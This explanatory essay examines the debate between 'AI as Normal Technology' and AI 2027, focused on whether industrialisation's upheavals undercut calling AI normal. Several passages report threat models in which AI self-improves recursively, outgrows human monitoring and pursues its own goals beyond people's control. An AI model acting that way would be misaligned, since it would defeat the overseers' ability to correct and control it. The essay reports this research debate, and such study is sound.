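# Does the industrial revolution count as "normal" technology? A dispute about AI and risk

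## What is the dispute, and what is a general-purpose technology?

Researchers disagree about which episodes in history are a guide to artificial intelligence (AI). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI is "normal technology". They mean that people should understand and treat it like other powerful technologies that spread through a whole economy, and their first examples are electricity and the internet. Critics point out that such technologies, steam power above all, radically changed the world. If the upheavals that followed the steam engine count as normal, they say, calling AI normal is little reassurance. Both sides think the same period of history supports their view.

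### Two texts from April 2025

"AI as Normal Technology", published on 15 April 2025, argues that AI will transform economies and societies over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it for a symposium at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a centre at Columbia University that works on free speech, and are expanding it into a book. They were previously known mainly for *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book about what AI can and cannot do. They expect the transformation to take decades because an invention must pass through several stages before it changes how people live. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, some people start using the products, and organisations, laws and habits then adjust, which is usually the slowest part. Narayanan illustrated these stages in slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. In his example, the large language model,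 the kind of system behind chatbots, is the invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on it. Early adoption means individuals making simple apps for themselves. The last stage, adaptation, would bring extreme personalisation of software. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because AI does good or harm only when somebody uses it, people can steer it at many points along the way.

Twelve days earlier, a research group called the AI Futures Project had published a very different text. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would be enormous, "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's material as a story. Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean co-wrote it.

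The scenario in *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which trains its AI mainly to help with AI research. In early 2026, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI, and by January 2027, with a newer model, three times as fast. This is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then speed up the work further. Through this loop, the company's systems become better than all humans at all tasks over the course of 2027, which *AI 2027* calls superintelligence. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race between the United States and China continues and one in which it slows.

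A scenario this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, as its authors knew. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth working through even when each is improbable. The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AI able to do virtually everything that top humans can do, faster and more cheaply. Later in 2025, in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, they gave 2030, 2035 and 2033.

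Neither text was a reply to the other, though readers treated them as a debate from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the timing was a coincidence, since the symposium had fixed their date. The direct exchange came later, when Alexander took the lead on the AI Futures Project's long rebuttal, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The rebuttal is almost entirely about how fast AI will advance and whether people can control it, and it mentions industrialisation only in passing, to guess at the timescale Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

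### General-purpose technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor classify AI as a general-purpose technology. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) argued that a few key technologies seem to drive whole eras of economic growth, and defined them by three features.

A general-purpose technology is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it as an input, because it performs a generic function they all need. The steam engine provided continuous rotary motion, as the electric motor did later. Sewing, polishing and cutting were not obviously tasks for a turning shaft, but people redesigned them around rotary motion once engines, and then motors, supplied it cheaply enough.

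A general-purpose technology also keeps improving. Between 1900 and 1930, the price of electric power fell steadily and motors grew more efficient. Over the same period, electric motors went from supplying less than 5% of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing to more than 80%.

Third, a general-purpose technology leads to further invention. Each advance in the technology makes it more profitable for its users to innovate, and their innovations in turn make it more profitable to improve the technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this "innovational complementarities." Their best example comes from the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg. A steam-powered factory carried power from a central engine along shafts and belts, so the owner had to group machines by how much power they drew and keep them near the engine. Small electric motors let owners put each machine where the flow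 of work required it, and they gained from the new layout as well as from the savings on energy.

The same feature helps explain why such technologies can take so long to deliver their benefits. When a factory owner finds a better layout, the motor manufacturer does not share in the owner's profits, and the owner does not capture the benefits that new demand for motors brings to everyone else. Each also has to guess what the other will invent next. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, arm's-length market dealings between the two sides therefore produce "too little, too late" innovation in both.

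Electrification fits the model fairly well. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005), a study of American data, dates electrification from 1894, when electricity supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry, to around 1929, when adoption levelled off. Edison had invented the light bulb fifteen years before 1894. New England textile mills at first used an electric motor only to turn the shafts that steam had turned before. Productivity growth fell as electrification arrived in the 1890s and began to rise only after 1915, with separately powered machines and centralised grids.

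Jovanovic and Rousseau caution that most technologies have each of the three marks to some degree, so general-purpose technologies differ from the rest only in degree. They also differ from one another. Electricity spread more evenly across industries than computing did, but computing improved much faster, with its price falling at least a hundred times as quickly.

AI is a strong candidate for a general-purpose technology. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) classes it as one on all three marks, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe it in the same terms in their Asterisk essay. The AI 2027 team accepts much of this too, and wrote there that AI is, broadly speaking, a normal technology until it can match top humans across the board. But the three marks concern how a technology spreads through an economy and what people invent with it. A technology could have all three and still do something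 that steam and electricity never did. Agreeing that AI is a general-purpose technology therefore doesn't settle how large its effects could be or whether it could act against its users.

### The industrial revolution

The industrial revolution was the change from hand and animal power to machines, coal and factories. It began in Britain around 1760 and spread abroad in the nineteenth century. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy 2025), a short history in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, treats steam power as the revolution's general-purpose technology, but steam was only one part of the change. The spinning jenny, invented in the 1760s, made yarn much cheaper but was worked by hand, and many early cotton mills ran on water power. Power looms mechanised weaving later, and railways came later still.

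People also had to organize themselves in new ways to use the machines. Mill owners gathered workers under one roof for fixed hours, investors pooled the money for railways, and Parliament legislated for both. Kishtainy adds that people changed how they invented things, finding ways to turn scientific knowledge into useful products. "Industrial revolution" thus refers to a cluster of technologies and institutions that developed together over several generations. Economic historians also count a second revolution, built on electricity, from the late nineteenth century, and a third, built on computing and communications, from the late twentieth. AI may be bringing a fourth. Without a number, "industrial revolution" normally means the first.

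This creates a mismatch between the two texts of April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of normal technology are single technologies, electricity and the internet. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare AI to the whole industrial revolution, which was much larger than any one of its machines. A reader can accept the first comparison and doubt the second, or think the two camps disagree more than they do because one chose a larger comparison. The like-for-like comparison for AI is the steam engine or the electric motor. A comparison with the whole revolution has to include everything that people build around AI, and the factories, railways and laws of the nineteenth century show how much that can be.

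### Size, speed and control

The word "normal" combines three questions about AI: how large its effects will be, how fast they will arrive, and whether people will stay in control of it. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. Electricity, for example, had very large effects, but they took decades to arrive, and it never had aims of its own.

The two camps disagree less about how big AI will be than their titles suggest. All five contributors to the Asterisk essay who had worked on *AI 2027* or "AI as Normal Technology" agreed that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor added that in the long run it could automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution led to the automation of most physical ones. Narayanan had made a similar point on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*. According to Wladawsky-Berger, who writes a blog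 on technology and business, he said that work once meant physical labour, that industrialisation changed the definition, and that AI will change it again. So the "normal" camp also compares AI to the industrial revolution, though some sympathetic readers have chosen milder comparisons. Ethan Zuckerman, setting out the argument of "AI as Normal Technology" in *Prospect* in June 2025, observed that neither electricity nor the internet had required a thorough overhaul of laws, economies and politics, a much milder description than one could give of industrialisation. The *AI 2027* camp expects AI to become more important than any other technology ever developed.

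They disagree more sharply about speed, including how to measure it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but point out that this use amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They think access is a poor measure of diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into actual use, together with the changes in habits, firms and laws that use requires. Alexander and colleagues reply in the AI Futures Project rebuttal that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. They also think the boldest adopters will set the pace, and they care most about AI companies, the government and the military. A hospital may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but an AI company faces no comparable delay in using its own latest model.

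The historical evidence partly supports each side. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* puts the gap between breakthrough and first usable product at fourteen years for electricity and six for both computing and AI. The next step, from usable product to mass standard, has stayed at about four years. Narayanan and Kapoor can grant that the early stages are getting shorter, because their case rests on the last stage, when organisations and laws adjust, and that stage has been slow in the past. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, identifies this as a central point of disagreement: past general-purpose technologies took decades to transform economies, but none of them could work on its own adoption. A sufficiently capable AI system might adapt itself to a firm's procedures and remove obstacles to its own adoption. If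 so, the precedents would no longer apply to the stage on which Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends.

Industrial history has least to offer on the question of control, at least in the sense of controlling machines that pursue goals, since no steam engine ever did. In the interview that Wladawsky-Berger summarises, Narayanan responds to the worry that AI systems might do so by arguing that power belongs to a system and its surroundings together, and that people decide those surroundings by choosing which decisions to hand over and with what supervision. Alexander and colleagues agree that auditing and monitoring will help while AI remains near human level, but they expect these methods to fail once AI systems are far more capable than the people watching them. They think AI will reach that point through recursive self-improvement, which is why it matters so much to them. In their guide, Narayanan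 and Kapoor doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks they have in mind lie outside the machine, but they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

Control has a second sense, which the nineteenth century illustrates well. A society can fully control its machines and still have very little say in how they affect it. Power looms worked as intended, but the wages of Manchester's hand-loom weavers collapsed as the looms took over their trade. Kishtainy thinks governments are better placed now because they have tools for influencing the economy that governments lacked in the early nineteenth century. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on something similar when they argue that if AI takes decades to spread, institutions have decades to respond. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on institutions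 using the time. In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objects to a related inference, that if AI's impact is gradual, AI is continuous with past technologies. The critic accepts that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but denies that this would make AI normal.

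## What do the authors of "AI as Normal Technology" mean by "normal"?

Whether gradual effects would make AI normal depends on what "normal" means. Narayanan and Kapoor have explained the word several times since April 2025, and they have always held that a normal technology can transform the world. They have been less consistent about how much else they mean by it, and about what would show that AI isn't normal.

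### A contrast with superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor count "even transformative, general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet" as normal. They use the word to oppose a tendency they find in both utopian and dystopian forecasts to treat AI as something like "a separate species", highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. In their sense, AI is normal as long as it remains something that people use, however much or however quickly they change the world by using it.

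"AI as Normal Technology" presents its claim that AI is normal technology as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it. In all three, the paper describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control, which on its account requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

Someone can accept the description, the prediction or the prescription without accepting the other two. AI could be a tool today and stop being one in ten years, which would make the description true and the prediction false. Unlike a forecast, the prescription isn't refuted if AI departs from the usual pattern, because people can still urge a return to it. Since "normal" covers all three claims, it is hard to tell which one a critic has refuted.

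Narayanan defended the combination in a conversation with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly in the summer of 2025. He said the phrase is "not just a prediction about the future", because people "have the agency to shape it as normal technology". They can make sure that humans and institutions, rather than the logic of the technology, govern how AI spreads. This follows from the essay's rejection of technological determinism, the idea that a technology determines its own effects on society. It also makes normality conditional, because people and institutions can fail to keep AI normal.

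"AI as Normal Technology" described what its authors considered the median outcome, gave no probabilities, and said that it was stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition against every objection. Still, it offered predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like normal technology. For instance, it predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. It also warned of the damage that drastic policies would do "if AI turns out to be normal technology", so in April 2025 it was treating AI's normality as an open question.

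### Three uses of the industrial revolution

Narayanan and Kapoor did not list steam power alongside electricity and the internet, but they discussed the industrial revolution elsewhere in the essay, for three different purposes.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses the industrial revolution partly to explain how far ahead it tries to look. The paper argues that at the dawn of industrialisation it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like and how to prepare for it, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. It sees us in the same position with AI. It describes a world with AI far more advanced than today's, and says only that what comes after is unknown. "Normal" therefore applies to the period for which the paper considers planning useful. The comparison also puts the present at the start of a change that might prove as long and as deep as industrialisation,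 which is a bigger claim than it first appears.

Narayanan and Kapoor also used the industrial revolution to explain what will happen to work. As machines took over manual tasks, people invented many ways to operate and monitor them, and much factory work now consists of doing so. They expect cognitive work to go the same way, with a growing share of every job devoted to controlling AI. In the World Bank slides, Narayanan added specifying what AI should do. Under this comparison, almost every occupation could change while people stay in charge. The comparison leaves out the transition, during which workers such as Manchester's weavers lost their livelihoods.

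Narayanan and Kapoor cite the industrial revolution as a precedent for harms that fall short of catastrophe but could affect whole societies. The harms they list for AI include entrenched discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule. The industrial revolution brought rapid urbanisation, harsh working conditions and exploitation, and so helped to produce both industrial capitalism and, in response, socialism and Marxism. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is normal, these risks matter far more than the catastrophic ones, because they arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests. They consider such harms extremely serious, though unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

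Anyone who objects that industrialisation was brutal is therefore repeating a point Narayanan and Kapoor made themselves. They did not call the industrial revolution normal, but they came close by using it as a model for what normal AI would do to jobs and the social order.

### What "normal" does not mean

Many readers took the word as reassurance anyway. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, under the heading "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable", and admitted that they could have been more explicit about this in April. Powerful technologies, from cars to social media, have typically had social effects that nobody foresaw, because those effects depend on how people and technology interact and can't be predicted from the technology alone. Their recent examples included the popularity of AI companions and "AI psychosis",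 the delusions that some users developed with chatbots that agreed with them too readily. Both surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not materialise.

Their best illustration is "What 2026 looks like", a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo, who is in the other camp. Narayanan and Kapoor found its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but its predictions about social effects were, on the whole, wrong even about the direction of change, as Kokotajlo conceded on a podcast. If no one can predict the social effects of AI three to five years ahead, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, then knowing that AI is normal doesn't tell a government what to expect. They accept this, and think it makes AI a harder problem for institutions, which will have to react quickly to things they could not foresee.

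The guide also explains the title. Ideally, they wrote, they would have called the essay simply "AI as Technology". They kept "normal" to signal an alternative to what they considered the dominant view, that AI is an exception to history. They left out "a" before "normal" because they meant the whole family of technologies called AI, not one kind, such as large language models. They meant only that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they denied that they had sorted technologies into normal and abnormal ones and put AI among the normal.

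Even sympathetic readers have questioned the word "normal". Zuckerman, who likes the argument, worried in Prospect that it suggests a technology that behaves in ways people understand. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is "just the wrong word" if the view allows AI to develop gradually, over a few decades, into systems that can stand in for people in much of what they do. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship, thought the confusion might be useful, writing that the label would lead to "constructive misinterpretation" and could become a catchphrase to rival "surveillance capitalism".

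The term did catch on, and so did the misinterpretation. A year later the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still felt he had to explain that the authors had never called AI boring or unimportant. Some critics of the AI industry dislike the word for the opposite reason. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Audrey Watters (2026) recalled that the same authors' previous book was called *AI Snake Oil* and noted that calling AI normal is a very different claim, at least rhetorically.

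Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in the guide, arguing that many causal steps separate an improvement in what AI can do from its effects on society, which arise only when AI is used. They concluded that people can worry less about how fast capabilities advance and should concentrate on deployment. They applied this even to AI that improves itself, arguing that it could not overcome external limits by redesigning itself.

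In their view, anyone who shares this causal picture accepts the normal technology thesis, whatever particular effects they expect. They acknowledged that this makes the thesis look "almost tautological" to many readers, and they called it "a very weak claim". They thought it worth stating because people who expect superintelligence reject it. They observed that two contradictory worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them.

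Narayanan and Kapoor declined for the same reason to answer Alexander's July 2025 rebuttal point by point. They thought Alexander had argued in good faith but mostly talked past them, because the two sides disagreed about which questions were decisive, and they expected that any reply would talk past Alexander in turn. As an example, they cited Alexander's response to the prediction about forecasting and persuasion, which was that there was no reason for evolution on the African savannah to have brought human forecasting to its highest possible level. But Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability, so they had not meant a biological limit. They preferred moderated conversations, and had held eight to ten of them with various people over the previous year.

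The example supports them, but not every disagreement with Alexander is a misunderstanding. In the AI Futures Project rebuttal, Alexander and colleagues also call the dispute "paradigmatic", but they trace it to recursive self-improvement. On that subject, the two sides understand each other well enough and disagree about a matter of fact.

### When AI would stop being normal

Two months after the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor did say what would make AI stop being normal, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The article grew out of a July 2025 workshop where Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini joined a search for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote the first draft of a joint statement, and Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Lifland joined in. Alexander was not one of the authors.

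In the statement, both sides agreed that, broadly speaking, AI is a normal technology until it reaches strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, including learning, adapting to new situations, working alone and coordinating with other AI systems. By this they meant that when AI takes over a task, the people who did it can probably move to another. Automating one part of AI research speeds up progress, but not dramatically, because some other part holds up the rest. AI serves mostly as a tool and doesn't work alone for long periods, and industries hand tasks over slowly, as they come to trust the systems and build what they need to use them. In a footnote, the AI 2027 authors added that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if there is a long interval between AI that matches top humans at many jobs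 and AI that matches them at nearly all.

Both sides also agreed that strong AGI "would not be a normal technology" if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. By definition, such systems would be better than people at moving to new tasks, so displaced workers would have no obvious jobs to move to. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this to happen. They regard AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so they doubt that anyone can produce it in a laboratory by making language models larger. Developers would need long interaction with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years.

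Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework might stay useful if strong AGI came about gradually, although they consider the end of that process too distant to plan for. The same capability could thus arrive in a normal or an abnormal way. This partly answers the complaint that "normal" is the wrong word for AI that can eventually do most human work, because Narayanan and Kapoor use the word to describe how AI reaches that point. The answer will not satisfy a reader who cares mainly about the outcome.

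Narayanan's remarks on recursive self-improvement have changed in the same direction. In the 2025 conversation with O'Reilly, Narayanan said that if it ever arrived, it would follow the usual patterns. A year later, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. The September 2025 guide had a similar qualification in a footnote, but in the keynote it was part of the main claim. Narayanan still held that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but expected future jobs to be radically different. The keynote ended by imagining a "co-superintelligence" of humans and AI.

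In *At a glance*, an index of their writing, Narayanan and Kapoor now include the keynote among the "foundational essays" they recommend as an account of their framework. They planned to finish their book on normal technology in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

### What the word covers

"Normal" has more to do with control than with size or speed. When "AI as Normal Technology" contrasts normal technology with a separate species, it is contrasting a tool with an independent agent, and every later explanation keeps that contrast. Control in this sense does not require AI to share human values. In the joint statement for Asterisk, all the authors agreed that alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with people's values and expectations, remained unsolved, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor differ most from the AI 2027 authors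 in thinking that other safeguards can keep AI under control. According to their guide, doing this without solving alignment is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

"Normal" also means that people are slow to adopt even the technology they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in the guide that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They had once attributed the feeling that AI is arriving like a tsunami to a cognitive bias, but now thought this was mostly wrong. In the 1990s people got used to the internet gradually, as prices fell and they tried it at work or at a friend's house. AI differs in an important way, because new features become available to everybody immediately and people have to keep deciding whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think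 this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster.

The argument from slow diffusion does not cover deliberate harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson, who accepted their account of the labour market but not their view of AI's dangers. They pointed out that they had always made separate arguments about jobs and misuse. Only the first rests on slow diffusion. The second rests on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, since a criminal with a new tool "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They do not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and think that schools, hospitals and power grids with weak defences will be at real risk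 from cyberattacks. So when they call AI normal, they are not promising that its dangers will arrive slowly, and the comparison with electrification, which took decades, does not extend to attackers.

The word "normal" is least informative about how large AI's effects will be. Narayanan and Kapoor place their expectations about jobs towards the aggressive end of the range among economists who study the subject. Yet the introduction to the joint statement describes them as expecting gradual, year-on-year growth of the kind that came with electricity or the internet, and not "a radical break in the arc of human history". This is hard to reconcile with their remark, in the same document, that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks as industrialisation automated most physical ones, unless a radical break means a sudden one. In that case, they are ruling out sudden change without setting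 a limit on how much AI eventually changes.

### Did the clarifications change the claim?

In September, the authors clarified their claim about the size of AI's impact but did not retreat from it. The April essay opens by comparing AI to electricity, and it discusses the misery of early industrial cities. It also says that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. A critic who says the authors only realized in September that normal technologies can be disruptive has not read the April essay closely.

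The restated thesis is weaker than the original. In April Narayanan and Kapoor forecast a median outcome, with effects over decades, and made predictions that events could contradict. In September they separated the core of the thesis from any particular effect AI might have. If AI learned to beat trained teams at forecasting elections, one of the April essay's predictions would have failed, but the core thesis would be unaffected. They also told readers who had come to favor their view after the disappointing release of GPT-5, an OpenAI model, that they might have misunderstood it. The framework predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, so neither a poor model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it. This position is consistent, but fewer events could now change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds.

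They did propose one way to test their view. They run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which measures how well AI agents perform, and they planned to turn it into a warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform an area of work. If agents cross those thresholds, they wrote, it will "much more acutely stress" their claim that the main barriers are not technological. If capable agents still spread slowly, that would be stronger evidence for their view than they have from a period when agents were unreliable.

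Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the claim was weak from the beginning and still contradicts the superintelligence view. That is logically possible, because if rapid superintelligence is an extreme idea, a historian's ordinary expectations are enough to contradict it. But only the first steps of the restated thesis are modest. Almost everyone can accept that AI has to be used before it does good or harm. To worry less about the speed of progress, Narayanan and Kapoor also need the path from capability to effect to be long in every case, and it is short when an AI company uses its newest model for its own research. They also need AI to be unable to remove the limits that lie outside it. Neither of these further claims follows from the modest one or is close to a tautology, and AI 2027 rejects both.

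The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argued that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can do everything a human can do, but better. If it can, it is almost tautological that no jobs will be left for people, and if it can't, that some will. This leaves out adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor insist is a separate stage, since firms, customers and regulators would still have to let AI do a job that it could do in principle. But Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if it came within a decade, so they accepted that the precedents stop applying at some level of capability.

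That agreement restored much of what the September restatement had removed. It committed Narayanan and Kapoor to a testable forecast that strong AGI will not be in use by about 2035. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen were uncertain, but thought such AI was more likely than not to arrive by then.

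## How does the objection from the industrial revolution run?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a normal technology can transform the world. People who raise the objection from the industrial revolution take them at their word, and ask why anybody should then find the label comforting. Written out in steps, the argument is short:

1. General-purpose technologies count as normal, even when they transform society.
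2. General-purpose technologies, steam power above all, drove the industrial revolution.
3. The industrial revolution radically changed economies, warfare and the balance of power between countries, and it did serious harm to many of the people who lived through it.
4. So a normal technology can have effects that are neither mild nor safe.
5. So "AI is normal technology" does not imply that AI's effects will be mild or safe.

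The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to dispute the definition, the role given to steam, or the history.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the definition, so they could say that steam doesn't belong with electricity and the internet, but that would weaken their case. Steam has all three marks of a general-purpose technology, and their thesis is that AI resembles powerful technologies of that kind. If they excluded every technology that had caused an upheaval, "normal" would come to mean "harmless", and they would have to show that AI is harmless before they could call it normal.

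Steam was only one part of the industrial revolution, so a critic can't attribute the whole of it to the steam engine. But the objection still works if steam was a major cause of what happened. Blaming mill owners and politicians instead of the engines doesn't weaken the objection much, because Narayanan and Kapoor insist that a technology's effects depend on how people use it, and AI will have owners and politicians too.

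Narayanan and Kapoor already accept much of the history, at least on the economic side. In the slides for his World Bank talk, Narayanan wrote that "a near-total redefinition of work has happened before" and gave the industrial revolution as the analogy. But they deliberately left military AI out of their April 2025 essay because, they said, it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. A critic who cares mainly about armies and empires is therefore pointing to a gap in the essay and will find little in it to dispute.

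Even a friendly summary of the essay's view can sound alarming. Thompson, who admires the essay, listed what it treats as normal for a new technology: bubbles and monopolies, as with the railways and Standard Oil; the loss of some kinds of work, as when the internal combustion engine eliminated farm work; an "early period of safety chaos", as in American meatpacking and coal mining; and arms races between attackers and defenders. None of these is mild, and the "safety chaos" in coal mining killed miners. The list is reassuring only because each item ends well: regulators catch up, new jobs appear, and the arms race settles into a new balance "without destroying the world". But calling a technology "normal" doesn't establish that societies come through such upheavals. The list also can only include arms races that the world survived, because nobody would be alive to record one that destroyed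 it.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The argument works by counterexample. One normal technology with violent effects is enough to show that "normal" does not mean "mild", so the critic doesn't need to show that steam was typical. In the same way, one death cap is enough to show that a mushroom isn't safe just because it is natural, however many other mushrooms are good to eat.

For the same reason, the argument cannot show that AI will probably be catastrophic. One death cap does not show that the next mushroom will probably be deadly. To say that AI will probably be catastrophic, we would need some idea of how often normal technologies cause disaster, and they include electricity and the internet, whose arrival few people would call a catastrophe.

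In arguments about AI, "catastrophe" usually means that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The industrial revolution would be an odd precedent for that. If AI repeated the industrial revolution exactly, many people would lose their livelihoods, some countries would come to dominate others, and later generations would be much richer. That would be terrible for a great many people, and a good reason to prepare, but it would not be a catastrophe in this sense.

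To reach the strong conclusion, a critic has to add a claim about AI in particular, most commonly that AI systems will pursue their own goals and people will be unable to stop them. But such an AI would not be normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because they use the word for technology that people control. So a critic cannot grant for the sake of argument that AI is normal and then conclude that it will take over. A critic could stay within their terms by arguing that people will use AI to build terrible weapons or to run a permanent dictatorship. That argument would depend on how weapons and dictatorships work, and the history of the industrial revolution would add very little to it.

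The label still gives some reassurance under the weak conclusion, and critics would go too far if they said it gave none. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI will remain a tool and its effects on the economy will take decades, which is very good news for anyone who expected a machine takeover in 2027. But the label doesn't settle how badly things can go while people are still in charge, and the industrial revolution bears on that question.

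### What Scott Alexander wrote

Alexander, probably the best-known critic of the normal technology thesis, comes close to this objection but doesn't state it in either of his two long pieces on the subject. The three debates mentioned in the AI Futures Project rebuttal don't contain his version either, because Kokotajlo and Lifland represented the project in them.

Narayanan and Kapoor used electricity as an example of something nobody at the start of industrialisation could have predicted, but they did not say how long the normal period of AI would last. In their July 2025 rebuttal, Alexander and his colleagues used the analogy to estimate its length. They put the gap between industrialisation and electrification at 50 to 100 years, depending on where one places the start and peak of each. They called this a guess and allowed that Narayanan and Kapoor might have 25 years in mind, or 200.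 The guess is loose, since about 130 years passed between the 1760s and the first electrified factories of the 1890s.

Alexander and colleagues argue that people should prepare even if the crisis really is that far off, since a long delay only means that "it will be a problem for our children, rather than ourselves". They compare AI to antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing, which would be easier to deal with now if earlier generations had started sooner. They think leaving the next generation unprepared for advanced AI would be a betrayal.

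This is a good argument for acting early, but it differs from the objection from the industrial revolution. Alexander and colleagues put the danger after the normal period, when something much more capable arrives, and they read industrialisation as the time to prepare. The objection is that technology can do harm during the normal period itself. In 1830, for example, it could already ruin a hand-loom weaver in Manchester, before electricity came into use.

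Alexander and colleagues come closer to this objection in a passage about COVID-19. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its spread in Wuhan, while "base-raters" pointed out that most of the world, most of the time, does not change very quickly. Alexander and colleagues think Narayanan and Kapoor make the base-raters' mistake when they set aside risks they regard as speculative. The critic who brings up the industrial revolution has a different complaint. This critic is a kind of base-rater too, but one who looks at a longer record and finds many upheavals in it. Alexander and colleagues expect Narayanan and Kapoor to point out that the record in 2020 also included plagues, and to argue that COVID was therefore an ordinary, foreseeable risk. They answer that people did not treat it as one at the time.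 Similarly, someone could know that industrialisation was violent and still hear "normal" as a reason to relax.

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) cites the normal technology team only once, as a reason to leave some probability for very late dates. He gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and guesses that it would take another ten years to do even half of those jobs in practice. He bases that guess on personal computers, which took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in them, and on the fact that AI is spreading faster. He also thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AI systems too powerful for people to stop will want to eliminate humanity, and that the chance would be 50% if companies took only as much care over safety as ordinary commercial incentives encourage. He bases these estimates of danger on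 what values training gives to AI systems and whether researchers can learn to control those values in time, rather than on the history of technology. His fears depend on the premise that AI will have aims of its own, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject and which the objection from the industrial revolution does not need.

### Five transitions and a bet

David Manheim (2026) gives a much fuller version of the objection in a May 2026 LessWrong post, *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*. He accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI and disputes only their prediction, because he thinks technological revolutions have gone worse than they suppose. His intended conclusion falls between the weak one and the strong one. He argues that the largest changes in technology tend to harm most of the people who live through the early part, and that the benefits come later.

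Manheim starts with farming and industry. Farming brought more food and, by his account, some ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives. Industry brought cheap goods, but also dangerous factories, pollution and disease, with mortality rising in the mid-nineteenth century. He admits that these two cases gave him the idea, so they can't also test it. He asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history to widen the sample, leaving out language and fire because nobody has data on them. He then asked whether one could plausibly argue that each had, on balance, been bad in the near term for most of the people it immediately affected.

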